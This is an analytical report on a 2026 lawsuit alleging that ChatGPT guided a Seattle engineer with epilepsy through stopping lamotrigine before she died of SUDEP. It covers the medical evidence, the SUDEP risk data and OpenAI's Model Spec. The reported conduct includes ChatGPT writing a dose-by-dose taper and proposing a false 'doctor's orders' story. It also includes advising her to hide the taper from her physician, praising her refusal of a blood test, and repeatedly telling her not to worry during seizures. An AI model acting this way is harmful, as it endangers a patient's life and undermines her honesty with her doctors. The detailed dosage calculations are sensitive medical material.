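Wan had petitioned for an employment-based green card in 2022, and her application was ready for evaluation by the fall of 2025, Cara reports. Applicants need a medical exam by a government-approved doctor. Around 19 January 2026, three days into the taper, Wan asked ChatGPT whether 150 milligrams would look better than 200 on her blood or medication record.

The complaint, as summarized by IT之家, alleges that ChatGPT agreed and said a lower dose was less likely to make an immigration officer ask for more documents. It also alleges that ChatGPT later advised Wan to tell the examiner that she was tapering on a doctor's orders. KIRO 7's *Seattle woman's family sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, no doctor had recommended the taper.

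Wan asked about appearances, but answering her didn't require a lie. If she had been taking 150 milligrams by the time of the exam, a record showing 150 would have been accurate. On this account, the false statement about a doctor's orders came from ChatGPT, though the full chat could show that Wan had asked for a cover story.

The advice was bad even as immigration advice. The exam mainly checks for certain infectious diseases, missing vaccinations, drug abuse and disorders linked to dangerous behavior. For someone of Wan's age, the routine blood tests check for tuberculosis and syphilis and don't measure lamotrigine. Epilepsy alone isn't a medical ground for refusal. An examiner who wanted to know more would probably have asked for a letter from her neurologist, who would have found a steady dose easier to explain than a taper he knew nothing about.

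Lying was also risky because a willful misrepresentation of a material fact can permanently bar someone from a green card unless the government grants a waiver. A false statement about who ordered a taper might not count as material, but Wan had little to gain by taking that risk.

### The appointment on 29 January

Ten days later, Wan had an appointment with her primary-care doctor. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told her beforehand not to mention the taper. This is the clearest allegation that ChatGPT proposed hiding the taper from a doctor treating her. Cara, EconoTimes and IT之家 all attribute the advice to the chatbot, and none mentions a question from Wan that prompted it. But Wan may have just asked whether she should tell the doctor, and a journalist could easily leave that out of a short summary.

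According to IT之家, the doctor at the appointment asked Wan for a blood test to measure her lamotrigine level, and she declined. Primary-care doctors don't usually order this test without a reason. The doctor may have been responding to side effects or new symptoms that Wan reported, or routinely checking a drug that someone else prescribed.

All three accounts describe ChatGPT praising Wan after she refused the test, and Cara quotes the phrase "very robust avoidance strategy", but none describes it telling her in advance to refuse. By these accounts, the refusal was her own decision, although it followed naturally from the earlier advice, since she could hardly hide a taper while letting the doctor measure the drug.

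The praise is still damaging for OpenAI. According to IT之家, the complaint alleges ChatGPT wrote that the test might reveal unstable levels of the drug. If the quotation is accurate, ChatGPT went beyond respecting a patient's right to decline a blood test, because it praised the refusal even though it wrote that the test could have exposed the effects of the taper.

### What her doctors could have learned

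No doctor has publicly described the appointment, so what disclosure or a blood test would have changed is a matter of inference.

The test would have revealed less than a reader might expect. A patient's average lamotrigine level is roughly the daily dose divided by the volume of blood plasma the body clears of the drug each day. That volume is typically about 38 to 50 liters for a 60-kilogram adult who takes no interacting medicines, so 400 milligrams a day would produce a level of about 8 to 10 micrograms per milliliter.

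If the taper was even, Wan was taking about 190 milligrams on 29 January. Allowing for the day or two that blood levels lag behind a falling dose, her level would have been around 4 to 6. The complaint cites a laboratory reference range of 3 to 14, the usual levels in treated patients, so the laboratory would probably not have flagged a result of 5.

Cara writes that the test would have revealed her sinking levels. It would have needed an earlier result for comparison, because people on the same dose can have very different levels. If Poolos had a measurement from when she was taking 400 milligrams, a drop of about half would have been obvious. Without one, a careful doctor might have thought 5 a little low for the dose and asked whether she had missed any tablets.

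She may have been taking less than an even taper implies, because the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). If she was down to 150 milligrams, her level would have been about 3 to 4, and at 100 milligrams it would probably have been below the range. A faster taper would therefore have made the test more likely to detect the reduction.

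Results can also take several days, because many clinics send lamotrigine samples to an outside laboratory. On an even taper, Wan would have been taking about 130 milligrams by 2 February, so the doctor would have seen a level from an earlier, higher dose.

Telling the doctor would have worked much better. Wan could have said in one sentence that she had been reducing her dose for 13 days, was down to about half, and planned to reach zero in less than two weeks. A primary-care doctor would probably then have asked about seizures and called Poolos's clinic the same day. Poolos thought stopping the drug would have been malpractice, so he would almost certainly have told her to stop reducing her dose.

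She could also have gone back to a higher dose fairly easily, without the slow restart, because she was apparently still taking lamotrigine every day. Her doctors could probably have returned her to 400 milligrams within days, prescribed a rescue medicine for long seizures, and asked her to have someone stay with her.

Her doctors could also have taken her worry about interviews seriously, by looking for the cause of her slowed speech or writing a letter asking an employer for extra time in interviews. ChatGPT allegedly offered her a quick solution to a real problem, and her doctors could offer an alternative only if they knew she was worried enough to stop the drug.

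Telling her doctors wouldn't have guaranteed any of this. Wan was an adult and could have refused to raise her dose again, as she refused the test. But she had repeatedly written to ChatGPT about her fears over the taper, which suggests a firm warning from a doctor would have had a good chance of changing her mind.

### Who proposed secrecy

The idea of secrecy seems to have come from both Wan and ChatGPT, in different exchanges. Wan asked about cutting the antidepressant pills without telling her doctor, and she asked how a lower dose would look at the immigration exam. ChatGPT allegedly supplied the false story about a doctor's orders and, on 29 January, the advice to say nothing. The quotations about the antidepressant come partly from the Times review, but the coverage attributes both January episodes to the complaint. The clearest allegations that secrecy was ChatGPT's idea therefore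 rest on messages that the parents' lawyers selected.

Her parents dispute that she was secretive by nature. They told the Times that she used to tell them almost everything and was skeptical when ChatGPT got things wrong, according to IT之家. Her mother said it was as if someone had put a spell on her. Her parents may not know what she hid from her doctors, and their lawsuit gives them a reason to emphasize the chatbot's influence. Their account is better evidence that she became more secretive with them than that ChatGPT caused the change.

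The Times review does support the claim that ChatGPT weakened her trust in doctors. When Wan wrote that she didn't trust her doctors, ChatGPT replied that their advice was essentially about avoiding risk rather than what was best for her, IT之家 reports. But Wan was having seizures every month, so avoiding risk was a large part of what was best for her. The reply would still have sounded plausible, because some medical advice is defensive, and it gave her a reason to discount any warning from her doctors before she heard it.

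According to WPXI, the Times found that ChatGPT occasionally told Wan to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly didn't. The messages that told her to do so weaken any claim that the chatbot consistently tried to isolate her from medical care, so OpenAI can reasonably cite them and a jury should see them.

The value of ChatGPT's suggestions to see a doctor depends on when Wan received them. According to Cara's summary of the complaint, ChatGPT "at times" counseled her to talk with her doctor but eventually wrote the 25-day schedule, which suggests that at least some of this advice came before it. None of the coverage places such a message just before or after the 29 January appointment, when it would have been most useful. A general suggestion to see a doctor is also easy to ignore when the same chatbot wrote the schedule and, allegedly, advised her on what to leave out at the visit.

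The earlier chats may have shaped the later advice. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations if the user has that feature turned on. If Wan did, the model could have drawn on her approach to the antidepressant when she asked about lamotrigine, and suggested secrecy partly because she had wanted it before. The family's lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, argues more broadly, in remarks quoted by WPXI, that the model used what people told it to present itself as a "knowledgeable and warm guide".

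That would make it harder to say who first raised the idea of hiding medication from her doctor, because ChatGPT's suggestion in January could have come from a question Wan asked eight months earlier. But it wouldn't help OpenAI much, because a patient who has already asked about hiding a dose from her doctor is more likely to do it again, so the chatbot would have had more reason to urge her to tell the doctor about the taper.

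## January to February 2026: seizures during the taper and ChatGPT's replies

Before Wan reported any symptoms from the taper, ChatGPT had called her first request, a cut to 300 milligrams a day, "not only reasonable" but entirely achievable in her situation, according to 中国侨网, which cites the Times article. Poolos told the newspaper that, given her history, he wouldn't have considered even reducing her dose, and he called the idea irrational.

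When Wan began to describe symptoms, she was asking the same chatbot that had endorsed the plan to assess them. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so hours of messages in favor of a taper make another favorable message more likely.

### The first symptoms

Colliander writes that within a few days, Wan was describing confusion, gaps in time and episodes that resembled her earlier seizures. 凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026) also mentions confusion, but describes the gaps as memory loss. In both accounts, ChatGPT told her the symptoms were her brain readjusting. Both seem to rely on the Times review, so their agreement adds little evidence.

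It isn't clear when the "few days" began. Colliander's sentence comes after a description of the 29 January appointment, but they more likely began when the taper started on 16 January. If the dose fell evenly, Wan was still taking about 335 milligrams on 20 January, a cut of a sixth, and her blood level would have fallen by less than that. Seizures so early could have been a coincidence, because she already had a few every month, or the first cuts may have been steeper than the average. By 2 February, four days after the appointment, she would have been down to about a third of her full dose, and more seizures were to be expected.

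Confusion and lost time are typical of focal seizures, though anxiety and lack of sleep can also leave someone foggy. A side effect of lamotrigine should have faded as the dose came down, so new confusion during the taper suggested the epilepsy was the cause rather than the drug. The best evidence is Wan's comparison with her earlier seizures, because she knew what those were like, at least the ones she could remember.

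None of the coverage gives a count of Wan's seizures during the taper, which would be much more useful than a list of symptoms. Someone could probably make a rough count from her chats, since she wrote to ChatGPT every day or almost every day, and compare the episodes she described in January and February with those she described in the autumn, when she was on the full dose. The comparison would miss seizures she didn't notice. She may also have reported more of them in January because she was watching for trouble, but that would be an unlikely explanation for a jump from, say, one a week to one a day.

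### The explanation that her brain was adjusting

What ChatGPT told her was partly true, because the brain does have to readapt when a patient stops a long-used seizure drug. But that readjustment can itself make seizures worse, so it didn't mean the symptoms were harmless.

ChatGPT may have carried the idea over from other medicines. People coming off antidepressants often sleep badly and feel dizzy for a few weeks, and doctors commonly tell them this will pass. Wan had discussed antidepressants with the chatbot at length. But with lamotrigine, the most likely cause of lost time was the illness the drug had been treating.

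According to 星島日報, the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT led Wan to believe that dangerous withdrawal reactions were "positive results". The newspaper doesn't make clear whether that phrase comes from the chats or from the parents' lawyers. If ChatGPT used it, Wan had reason to see her symptoms as progress, which is worse than being told to wait for them to pass.

Either version took away her main reason to stop. A symptom is a useful warning only if the patient expects it more when the taper is going badly than when it's going well. ChatGPT had predicted that Wan's speech would improve as the dose fell, so once confusion and lost time counted as adjustment, good and bad days were both evidence that the plan was working. Almost nothing she was likely to experience at home could then count against the next dose cut. The plan apparently had no rule for when to stop, so her own alarm was the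 only safeguard left, and the explanation weakened it.

No report mentions a time limit in the explanation, such as a statement that some fogginess might last two or three days but no longer. A limit would have made the explanation less dangerous.

The advice would have been poor even if adjustment had been the likelier cause of the gaps in time. Pausing the taper to call the clinic would have delayed Wan by a few days, which mattered because her work permission was about to expire. But even if there was only a one in five chance that the gaps were seizures, few neurologists would have hesitated to pause, because continuing meant a one in five chance that she was removing a drug while her seizures were already getting worse.

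### Changes to the schedule after seizures

Schenk, the family's lawyer, said in a press release that ChatGPT wrote a dose-by-dose taper schedule and adjusted it when Wan had seizures, Colliander reports.

It isn't clear from Schenk's statement whether the adjustments slowed or sped up the taper. After a seizure, a doctor would normally have reversed the last cut, or at least postponed the next one. If ChatGPT slowed the taper, it did part of what a doctor would have done, and OpenAI could say so. But the lawsuit reportedly also alleges that ChatGPT sped up the reductions at some point. This would be one of the most serious allegations in the case if ChatGPT did so in response to seizures.

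If ChatGPT raised or lowered the dose because of the episodes, that would be hard to reconcile with its reassurance that they were a harmless adjustment. It would have been treating them as seizures when it set the doses, and any episode that called for changing the dose of a seizure drug was serious enough to mention to the doctor who prescribed it.

However, Schenk may be linking separate events. Wan kept asking for new timetables, and one of them may have come a day or two after a seizure without being a response to it. The dated messages should show which happened. The statement also comes from a lawyer arguing that ChatGPT practiced medicine, and a schedule that changed with the patient's symptoms supports that argument better than a fixed one.

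### The call with her father

In early February, Wan was on the phone with her father when the line went quiet for at least two minutes, 中国侨网 reports, citing the Times. The article describes this as a suspected seizure. The next day she told ChatGPT in Chinese what had happened and asked if it should be all right. ChatGPT replied that she didn't need to worry too much about her health.

This is the best-supported episode of the taper because Wan's father also noticed it. His memory alone would be limited evidence, since he is one of the two people suing OpenAI, but Wan wrote about the call the next day, months before the lawsuit. A bad connection could also explain the silence on the line, though she would then have had little reason to ask about her health.

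Two minutes of silence would fit a focal seizure and the confusion that follows it. A convulsion is less likely, since her father would probably have heard something. Wan may have known about the silence only because her father told her. If so, she had probably lost awareness. ChatGPT could have checked by asking what she remembered of the call.

A suspected seizure in the first five days of February was a reason for Wan to stop the cuts and call Poolos's clinic the same day, because her treatment wasn't stable. On an even taper, she would have been taking between 80 and 145 milligrams a day by then, down from 400, and would have reached zero in less than two weeks. Advice not to worry too much might be reasonable for a patient on stable treatment, for whom one short seizure usually isn't an emergency.

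Her father had also just heard something go wrong, and few other people were in a position to ask questions. He was in China, but he could have urged her to call a doctor or asked a friend in Seattle to stay with her. ChatGPT's reply made her less likely to tell him how serious the episode might be.

### At least 158 expressions of worry

The Times counted at least 158 expressions of worry about the reduction, or about six a day if all of them fell between 16 January and 11 February. The newspaper may have started counting with Wan's first questions earlier in January, which would lower the daily figure a little.

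The count is small relative to the total volume of her chats. At her 2025 average of about 1,500 messages a week, there would have been roughly 5,800 messages in those 27 days. The worries would make up about 3 percent of them, or 5 percent if half of the messages were ChatGPT's. Most of the conversation was about something else, or about the taper without any expression of fear. The count also depends on what the reporters treated as worry and on whether they counted three anxious messages in a row as one occasion or three.

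Even so, six a day suggests that the reassurance didn't last. Anxious people often ask whether they are safe, feel better for a while and then ask again. A friend asked the same question ten times would probably start to wonder whether the plan was the problem. ChatGPT could answer her again at any hour, and it often told her she was fine.

In one conversation, Wan wrote that she was "a little scared", and ChatGPT replied, "You have absolutely no need to worry." 中国侨网 places this exchange right after the phone call in its account but doesn't date it. Colliander also presents the reply as written once, while 星島日報 reports that ChatGPT gave this answer repeatedly when Wan described feeling unwell. The more detailed account is probably safer to rely on for how often ChatGPT used that exact sentence. ChatGPT gave similar reassurance at least once more, in its reply about the phone call.

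Telling a patient with active epilepsy that she has absolutely no need to worry about her taper is hard to defend in any context. Even a doctor who believed the taper was going well would not have said it, because a sensible amount of worry prompts a patient to report a seizure.

中国侨网 reports that ChatGPT occasionally suggested consulting a medical professional, but didn't do so in some of the conversations in which Wan described disturbing symptoms. None of the replies that 中国侨网 and Colliander quote or paraphrase includes advice to raise the dose again or get urgent care, though newspapers tend to choose the most striking messages.

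A better measure would be how many of the 158 worries ChatGPT answered with advice to see a doctor. Wan would look like someone who ignored repeated warnings if it gave that advice 100 times, but the occasional suggestion would count for little if it did so only ten times. The Times has the messages needed to work this out, and OpenAI presumably does too.

OpenAI could argue that someone who voiced fear so often understood the risk and chose to take it. This argument has some merit, since Wan was an intelligent adult who knew what her seizures were like. But she kept taking her doubts to ChatGPT, which suggests she hadn't made up her mind. This also gave ChatGPT at least 158 opportunities to reconsider the plan with her.

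### Zero milligrams

According to 中国侨网, ChatGPT told Wan in one of their last conversations, at about the time she reached zero, to stay at 0 milligrams the next day and to persevere even if she was having a hard day. Harrison Dupré quotes a longer English version of what is almost certainly the same message: "your speech is slow, your sleep is poor, you must persevere".

The message seems to come from the exchange in which Wan asked whether to go back on lamotrigine and taper more slowly. The question was sensible, and a doctor might have suggested something similar as a first step. By telling her to stay at zero, ChatGPT in effect told her that she could do without the drug.

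ChatGPT mentioned Wan's slow speech, even though she had started the taper to make her speech faster. If she reduced the dose evenly, she had been below 100 milligrams for most of a week by then, and she should have noticed some improvement if lamotrigine had been the main cause. Her continued slow speech suggests that the drug had never been the main cause or that something else was now slowing her down. ChatGPT treated the lack of the improvement it had promised as a hardship for her to endure.

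She may have needed more time. Some lamotrigine would have remained in her blood for several days after the last tablet, and a person can feel slow for a while after any big change in medication. But that was a reason to wait at a safe dose, under a doctor's care, to see whether her speech improved.

Wan's poor sleep was itself a warning, because lack of sleep is one of the most common triggers of seizures. Hospitals sometimes keep patients awake before a brain-wave recording to make abnormal activity easier to detect. Seizures during the night can also disrupt sleep without the person remembering them. Wan had lost the protection of her drug while she was also losing sleep. ChatGPT mentioned the bad nights and urged her to continue in the same sentence.

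"Persevere" also suggests an effort that will end. The taper was due to finish after about 25 days, but the risk of more seizures would have lasted for as long as she stayed off the drug.

### 11 February

Wan sent her last message on the night of 11 February. 中国侨网 reports that it was after 11 p.m. but gives no time zone. If the Times used New York time, it was after 8 p.m. in Seattle, and the three-hour difference could matter for estimating when she died.

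Colliander reports that when she asked about the pain in her head, ChatGPT answered that it was not dangerous. Taken alone, that answer may well have been correct, since most headaches are harmless and one would be unsurprising after several bad nights. The headache was also probably not a sign that she was about to die, because headaches aren't a recognized warning of SUDEP.

But headaches are also common after seizures, and someone who has had a seizure alone may have hit her head without remembering it. A helpline nurse would have asked whether she had fallen or had any gaps in her memory that day, and which medicines she was taking. ChatGPT already had the last answer, because it had told her to keep her lamotrigine dose at zero. According to Colliander, it told her the pain was not dangerous.

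## February 2026: the death and what the blood test shows

According to the complaint, Wan died on or about 12 February 2026 and was found in her apartment on 14 February. EconoTimes, citing the complaint, reports that the King County medical examiner determined the cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), and that a blood test after death measured 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per milliliter, below the laboratory's reference range of 3 to 14.

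The date of Wan's death is an estimate, though probably a close one. She sent her last message late on 11 February and most likely died that night or the next day. Her chats had averaged more than 200 messages a day in 2025, so even one day of silence would have been unusual.

### What a finding of SUDEP means

Harrison Dupré's phrase "died of a seizure" goes further than a finding of SUDEP, which doesn't require evidence of a seizure, though a seizure probably did come first. *Forensic neuropathology*, a 2026 update for pathologists, calls SUDEP "a diagnosis of exclusion", because no mark in the body identifies it. According to *Sudden unexpected infant death, sudden unexplained death in childhood*, a review that also covers epilepsy, deaths from injury or drowning don't count as SUDEP, and the examination must find no poison or physical abnormality that explains the death.

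This definition excludes deaths from a toxic substance but can include people with too little medicine in their blood, so the low lamotrigine level doesn't conflict with it. An examiner could have made the same diagnosis if Wan had taken every tablet, so the diagnosis alone is not evidence about the taper.

Researchers call a case "definite" SUDEP after a full autopsy and "probable" without one. None of the coverage describes what the examiner did beyond the drug test. If there was a full autopsy, it would almost certainly have revealed any brain hemorrhage, the most worrying explanation for the headache in Wan's last message.

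Status epilepticus, a seizure long enough to be a medical emergency, is harder to exclude. The definition of SUDEP excludes only documented cases of it, and a long seizure in an empty apartment may leave little trace. If she died of it, that wouldn't help OpenAI much, because stopping a seizure drug is a well-known cause of status epilepticus.

### How SUDEP probably happens

The exact mechanism is uncertain. *Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* (Jiang, Varughese and Kothare, 2025) describes the leading account, in which a tonic-clonic seizure disrupts the brain's control of breathing and heartbeat, breathing stops permanently, and then the heart stops.

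The best evidence on SUDEP comes from patients who died while hospital equipment was recording them. *Incidence and mechanisms of cardiorespiratory arrests in epilepsy monitoring units* (Ryvlin et al., 2013) collected such cases, including ten SUDEP cases with usable heart and breathing data. In those ten, the patient had a tonic-clonic seizure and then breathed rapidly, and within three minutes both breathing and heartbeat began to fail. Some patients recovered briefly, but breathing stopped for the last time within 11 minutes of the end of the seizure.

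A person lying face down after a convulsion may be too deeply unconscious to turn over. *Current perspectives in sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP)*, a 2026 review, reports that nearly two thirds of SUDEP deaths happen in bed, mostly with the person face down. Someone in the room can turn the person over, and *Sudden death in epilepsy* suggests that this is one reason supervision at night lowers the risk. No report describes where in the apartment Wan was lying.

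Some cases don't clearly fit this account. *Trend of Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy Incidence Rate* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) identified 44 probable cases in rural western China, and 25 of those people had no tonic-clonic seizure in the three months before they died. The researchers relied on interviews about each death, which can easily miss convulsions at night. But the result is a reason not to assume from the diagnosis alone that Wan's seizures had been getting worse.

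### How common it is, and who is most at risk

*Update on the Genetic Basis of Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* reports that a 2017 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology and the American Epilepsy Society put the yearly rate of SUDEP at 1.2 per 1,000 adults with epilepsy. The margin of error was 0.64 to 2.32. A 2018 pooled analysis of 45 groups of patients found a similar rate of 1.4 per 1,000.

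The risk for individual patients can differ greatly from the average. *Ranking the Leading Risk Factors for Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* puts the rate at about 2.5 to 6 deaths per 1,000 people a year among those whose seizures continue despite medication. It also lists frequent changes of seizure medication as a risk factor.

Two large studies show which patients are most at risk of SUDEP. *Clinical risk factors in SUDEP* (Sveinsson and colleagues, 2020) compared 255 people in Sweden who had died of SUDEP with 1,148 other people with epilepsy. Several later papers give its main results, including *Sudden death in epilepsy* and *Unexpected cardiorespiratory findings postictally and at rest weeks prior to SUDEP*. *SUDEP update 2026* summarizes the newer study, which followed 2,468 American patients from the time of their video and brain-wave monitoring. Thirty-eight died of SUDEP, a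 rate of about 4.8 per 1,000 patients a year.

| Risk factor | Swedish study | US study |
|---|---|---|
| Tonic-clonic seizures in the past year | Nearly 30 times the risk | 3.1 times, for three or more seizures |
| Tonic-clonic seizures at night | 15 times | Not given |
| Living alone | 5 times | 7.6 times |
| Tonic-clonic seizures and not sharing a bedroom | 67 times | Not given |

The figures in the first row differ so much partly because they compare different groups. The Swedish researchers compared people who had convulsions with people who had none, while the American figure compares people who had at least three a year with everyone else. *The Role of Loss‐of‐Function KCNH2 Variants in Cardiac Arrhythmias* cites a 5- to 22-fold risk for people with even one or two tonic-clonic seizures a year, compared with people who have never had one.

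The Swedish researchers found no clear increase in risk among people who had only other kinds of seizure. The type of seizure Wan had therefore matters more than the number, but none of the coverage identifies the type. The episodes she described to ChatGPT, with confusion and lost time, sound focal. But a focal seizure can spread and become a convulsion, and this happens more easily when a patient stops her medication.

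### Wan's risk before the taper

Even on her full dose, Wan was at higher risk than most people with epilepsy. Neurologists generally call epilepsy drug-resistant when two suitable drugs have failed to stop the seizures, and Wan's had apparently continued on at least two. No report explicitly states that she lived alone, but nobody found her for about two days.

A rough estimate based on the American study puts Wan's chance of dying of SUDEP in the 27 days from 16 January to 11 February, with no taper, between 1 in 900 and 1 in 3,000. This assumes that one in five of the study's patients lived alone, which is a guess. The study's average of 4.8 deaths per 1,000 a year would then mean a rate of about 2 among those who lived with someone and about 16 among those who didn't. Wan's risk would have been much lower if she never had convulsions.

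OpenAI's lawyers can fairly point out that SUDEP sometimes kills people who take their medication as prescribed. But Wan's high starting risk was also a reason to keep her on lamotrigine, since anything that multiplied that risk would raise her chance of dying by more than it would for a patient with mild epilepsy.

### Working backwards from 0.64

The measured level is about a fifth of the lower limit of the reference range. The time it would take to fall that far depends on the starting level, and no public document gives an earlier result for Wan. The example below assumes a level of 6 micrograms per milliliter at 400 milligrams a day, which is a little below the 8 to 10 typical of a 60-kilogram adult on that dose but well within the normal variation between people.

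A level of 6 falls to 3 after one half-life, to 1.5 after two and to 0.75 after three. It reaches 0.64 after log₂(6 ÷ 0.64), or about 3.2, half-lives.

Northstar Rx's label gives an average half-life of about 25 hours for healthy adults on repeated doses and about 33 hours after a single dose. The shorter figure probably fits Wan better, since she took the drug daily. At these half-lives, a level of 6 would take 3.4 to 4.4 days without any lamotrigine to fall to 0.64. Half-lives ranged from about 12 to 62 hours among the label's volunteers on repeated doses, so the true time could be much shorter or longer.

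One blood sample can't distinguish between a patient who stopped lamotrigine a few days earlier and one who had been taking a low dose for weeks. The blood level is roughly proportional to the dose, so someone with a level of 6 on 400 milligrams a day would settle at 0.64 on about 43 milligrams a day. If Wan's earlier level was 9 rather than 6, a level of 0.64 would fit either stopping 4 to 5.2 days earlier or taking about 28 milligrams a day.

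The first calculation assumes that she went from the full dose to nothing overnight, which isn't what the chats describe. An even taper that reached zero on 10 February would have left about 0.1 to 0.3 by 12 February. The measured level was at least twice that, so she may have taken more towards the end than an even taper allowed. If she took 100 to 150 milligrams a day until 9 February and then stopped, her level would have been roughly 0.3 to 1. That dose would fit IT之家's report that ChatGPT at one point set 150 milligrams as the lowest dose, and it would mean that the final drop to zero was large.

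That is only a hint, because small departures from the plan would have changed the level noticeably. A single 25-milligram tablet raises the level in a 60-kilogram adult by about 0.4. If she took one on her last evening, perhaps because she was frightened, that could account for most of the gap.

### How far to trust a test after death

Reference ranges come from samples taken from living patients, usually of serum, the liquid part of the blood, just before the next dose. After death, laboratories often have to test whole blood instead. A drug can then seep out of organs such as the liver into nearby vessels, so a sample from the heart may give a higher result than one from a leg vein. Decomposition can raise or lower the result. None of the coverage specifies the type of sample or where in the body it came from.

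The body clears lamotrigine mainly through the liver, which stops working at death, so the level in her blood would not have kept halving every day during the two days before someone found her in the apartment.

These problems make any exact dose or date unreliable, but they can't easily explain the low result. The true level would have to be nearly five times the measured one to reach even the bottom of the reference range. If the drug seeped into her blood from her organs after death, her level when she died was even lower than the measured one.

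The bottom of the range also doesn't mark the level at which seizures begin, since some patients do well at a level of 2 while others have seizures at 12.

### Whether she was taking less of the drug

She was almost certainly taking less than 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day. A single 200-milligram tablet would have raised her level by about 3, which, at an average half-life, would have taken more than two days to fall to 0.64. She is therefore very unlikely to have taken a tablet of that size in her last two days, whatever her earlier level was. Some other medicines speed up the removal of lamotrigine, and contraceptives containing estrogen can roughly halve its level, but someone taking 400 milligrams a day would still have far more in her blood than the test found.

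No report mentions a test of her hair, which could show more about the weeks before her death. Hair grows about a centimeter a month and takes up some lamotrigine as it grows, so the centimeter nearest the scalp would cover most of the taper. A test could distinguish a month of falling doses from a sudden stop in the last week, though it couldn't show individual dose cuts.

### Whether that raised her risk

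A lower dose very probably raised Wan's risk of SUDEP. *Sudden unexpected infant death, sudden unexplained death in childhood* lists missed medication as a risk factor, and in a second study from 2020 the Swedish group found almost three times the risk in people whose medical records mentioned it. But people who miss doses may differ in other ways, such as drinking more or sleeping less, which could explain part of the increase.

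Randomized trials largely avoid that problem. In a 2011 analysis, Ryvlin, Cucherat and Rheims pooled 112 trials in which people with drug-resistant epilepsy added either a new drug or a placebo to their usual treatment. The rate of definite or probable SUDEP was 0.9 per 1,000 people a year among those who received an effective dose of the new drug and 6.9 among those on placebo. Only about 20 people died of SUDEP across all the trials, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than sevenfold. The placebo patients also kept taking their usual drugs, while Wan apparently had no other seizure drug.

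One study points the other way. Aurlien and colleagues reported in 2012 that SUDEP was more common among Norwegian women who took lamotrigine than among women with epilepsy who didn't. If the drug itself were dangerous, taking less of it might have made Wan safer. But the study rested on very few deaths, and the larger Swedish study found no seizure drug that raised the risk. Wan's symptoms also suggest that her seizures were increasing during the taper, which matters more for the risk of SUDEP.

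### Whether it caused this death

Wan's parents allege that the reduction contributed to her death, WPXI reports, which is a weaker claim than that it was the only cause. Her epilepsy was a cause in any case, and so, probably, was having nobody there to help her. Poor sleep and the stress of losing her job may also have contributed. The medical question is whether she would have died that week if she had still been taking 400 milligrams a day, though a court will apply its own test of causation.

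Nobody can be certain whether Wan would have survived without the taper, but the increase in her risk gives a rough probability. If the taper multiplied her risk by R, the fraction of such deaths that would not have happened without it is 1 − 1/R. That is two in three if her risk tripled, and six in seven if it rose sevenfold. Her death is more likely to be a coincidence only if the taper less than doubled her risk, which seems unlikely for a patient with active epilepsy who had just come off her only reported seizure drug. A probability of 70 to 90 percent that she would otherwise have survived those days seems reasonable. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what type of seizures she had.

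Even so, most people who did what Wan did would have survived. If the taper made her seven times as likely to die, her chance of dying during those 27 days was about 1 in 120 to 1 in 400, so her survival until 11 February was poor evidence that the plan was safe. The low odds also don't make the taper a less likely cause, because the calculation starts from the fact that she died.

The full autopsy report could raise or lower the estimate. A bitten tongue would suggest a convulsion shortly before death, the kind of seizure lamotrigine was meant to prevent, but an unmarked tongue would mean little because many people have convulsions without biting their tongues. Serious scarring of the heart that the examiner had judged too minor to explain the death would make a coincidence more plausible. Data from a smartwatch, if she wore one, might show whether she had a convulsion and when her heart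 stopped.

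## OpenAI's rules on medical advice and the behaviour of GPT-4o

When Wan asked ChatGPT about her lamotrigine in January 2026, two OpenAI documents covered medical advice. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructed its models to give medical information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. Its usage policies prohibited customers from using ChatGPT for tailored medical advice without a professional's involvement. If the complaint and the Times describe the chats accurately, ChatGPT's replies violated the Model Spec, and OpenAI could argue that Wan's requests violated the usage policies.

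The Model Spec in force that month was dated 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes that version as adding principles for users under 18, while the existing ones still applied to adults. The wording on medical advice was therefore very probably the same as in the previous version, dated 27 October 2025.

The same announcement lists "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior" among the topics that call for extra care with teenagers. OpenAI had recognized secrecy as a warning sign, but the safeguard it described was for minors, and Wan was 31.

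### What the Model Spec asked for

Under OpenAI's rules, a model answering medical, legal or financial questions should "equip the user with information without providing definitive advice" that a licensed professional would be better able to give. It should also add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gets dizzy on standing up. An acceptable answer explains the usual cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and describes when to see a doctor. Telling the user only "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation. A bare refusal is also a violation in a similar example about buying shares.

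These rules therefore allowed a good answer to Wan's first question. ChatGPT could have outlined the possible causes of her slow speech, warned her about reducing the dose, and helped her write to Poolos. A personal schedule for stopping the drug is definitive advice under almost any interpretation. ChatGPT's occasional suggestions to see a doctor would have met the disclaimer requirement but not the main one.

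OpenAI had also foreseen this kind of mistake. The Model Spec's introduction gives "incorrect medication dosages" as an example of an error a model might make while trying to do what the user wants.

### Firm rules and defaults

Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can change it. The examples in the table come from the October 2025 version.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
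|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Respecting copyright; trying to prevent imminent physical harm |
| System | OpenAI | No erotica outside contexts such as science or art |
| Developer | OpenAI, or a business building on its models | No definitive medical advice |
| User | The user as well, by asking explicitly | Not misleading people |
| Guideline | The user as well, even by implication | Not avoiding a topic because it is controversial |

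The rule against abuse is at user level, so a user can switch it off by asking for insults as a joke. The rule on medical advice ranks above that but below root rules, which nobody can switch off. A hospital that builds a dosing tool for its pharmacists could instruct the model to give specific answers. A patient using ChatGPT doesn't have the authority to override the rule, so Wan's requests shouldn't have changed it, however often she asked.

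Users don't seem to have the power to change the default, because the Model Spec tells models to honor users' requests only where these don't conflict with developer-level instructions. However, OpenAI also writes that the Model Spec treats user and developer messages interchangeably unless both are present. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation may contain no separate developer message, so someone could argue that the user can then change the default as a developer can.

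### The comparison with copyright

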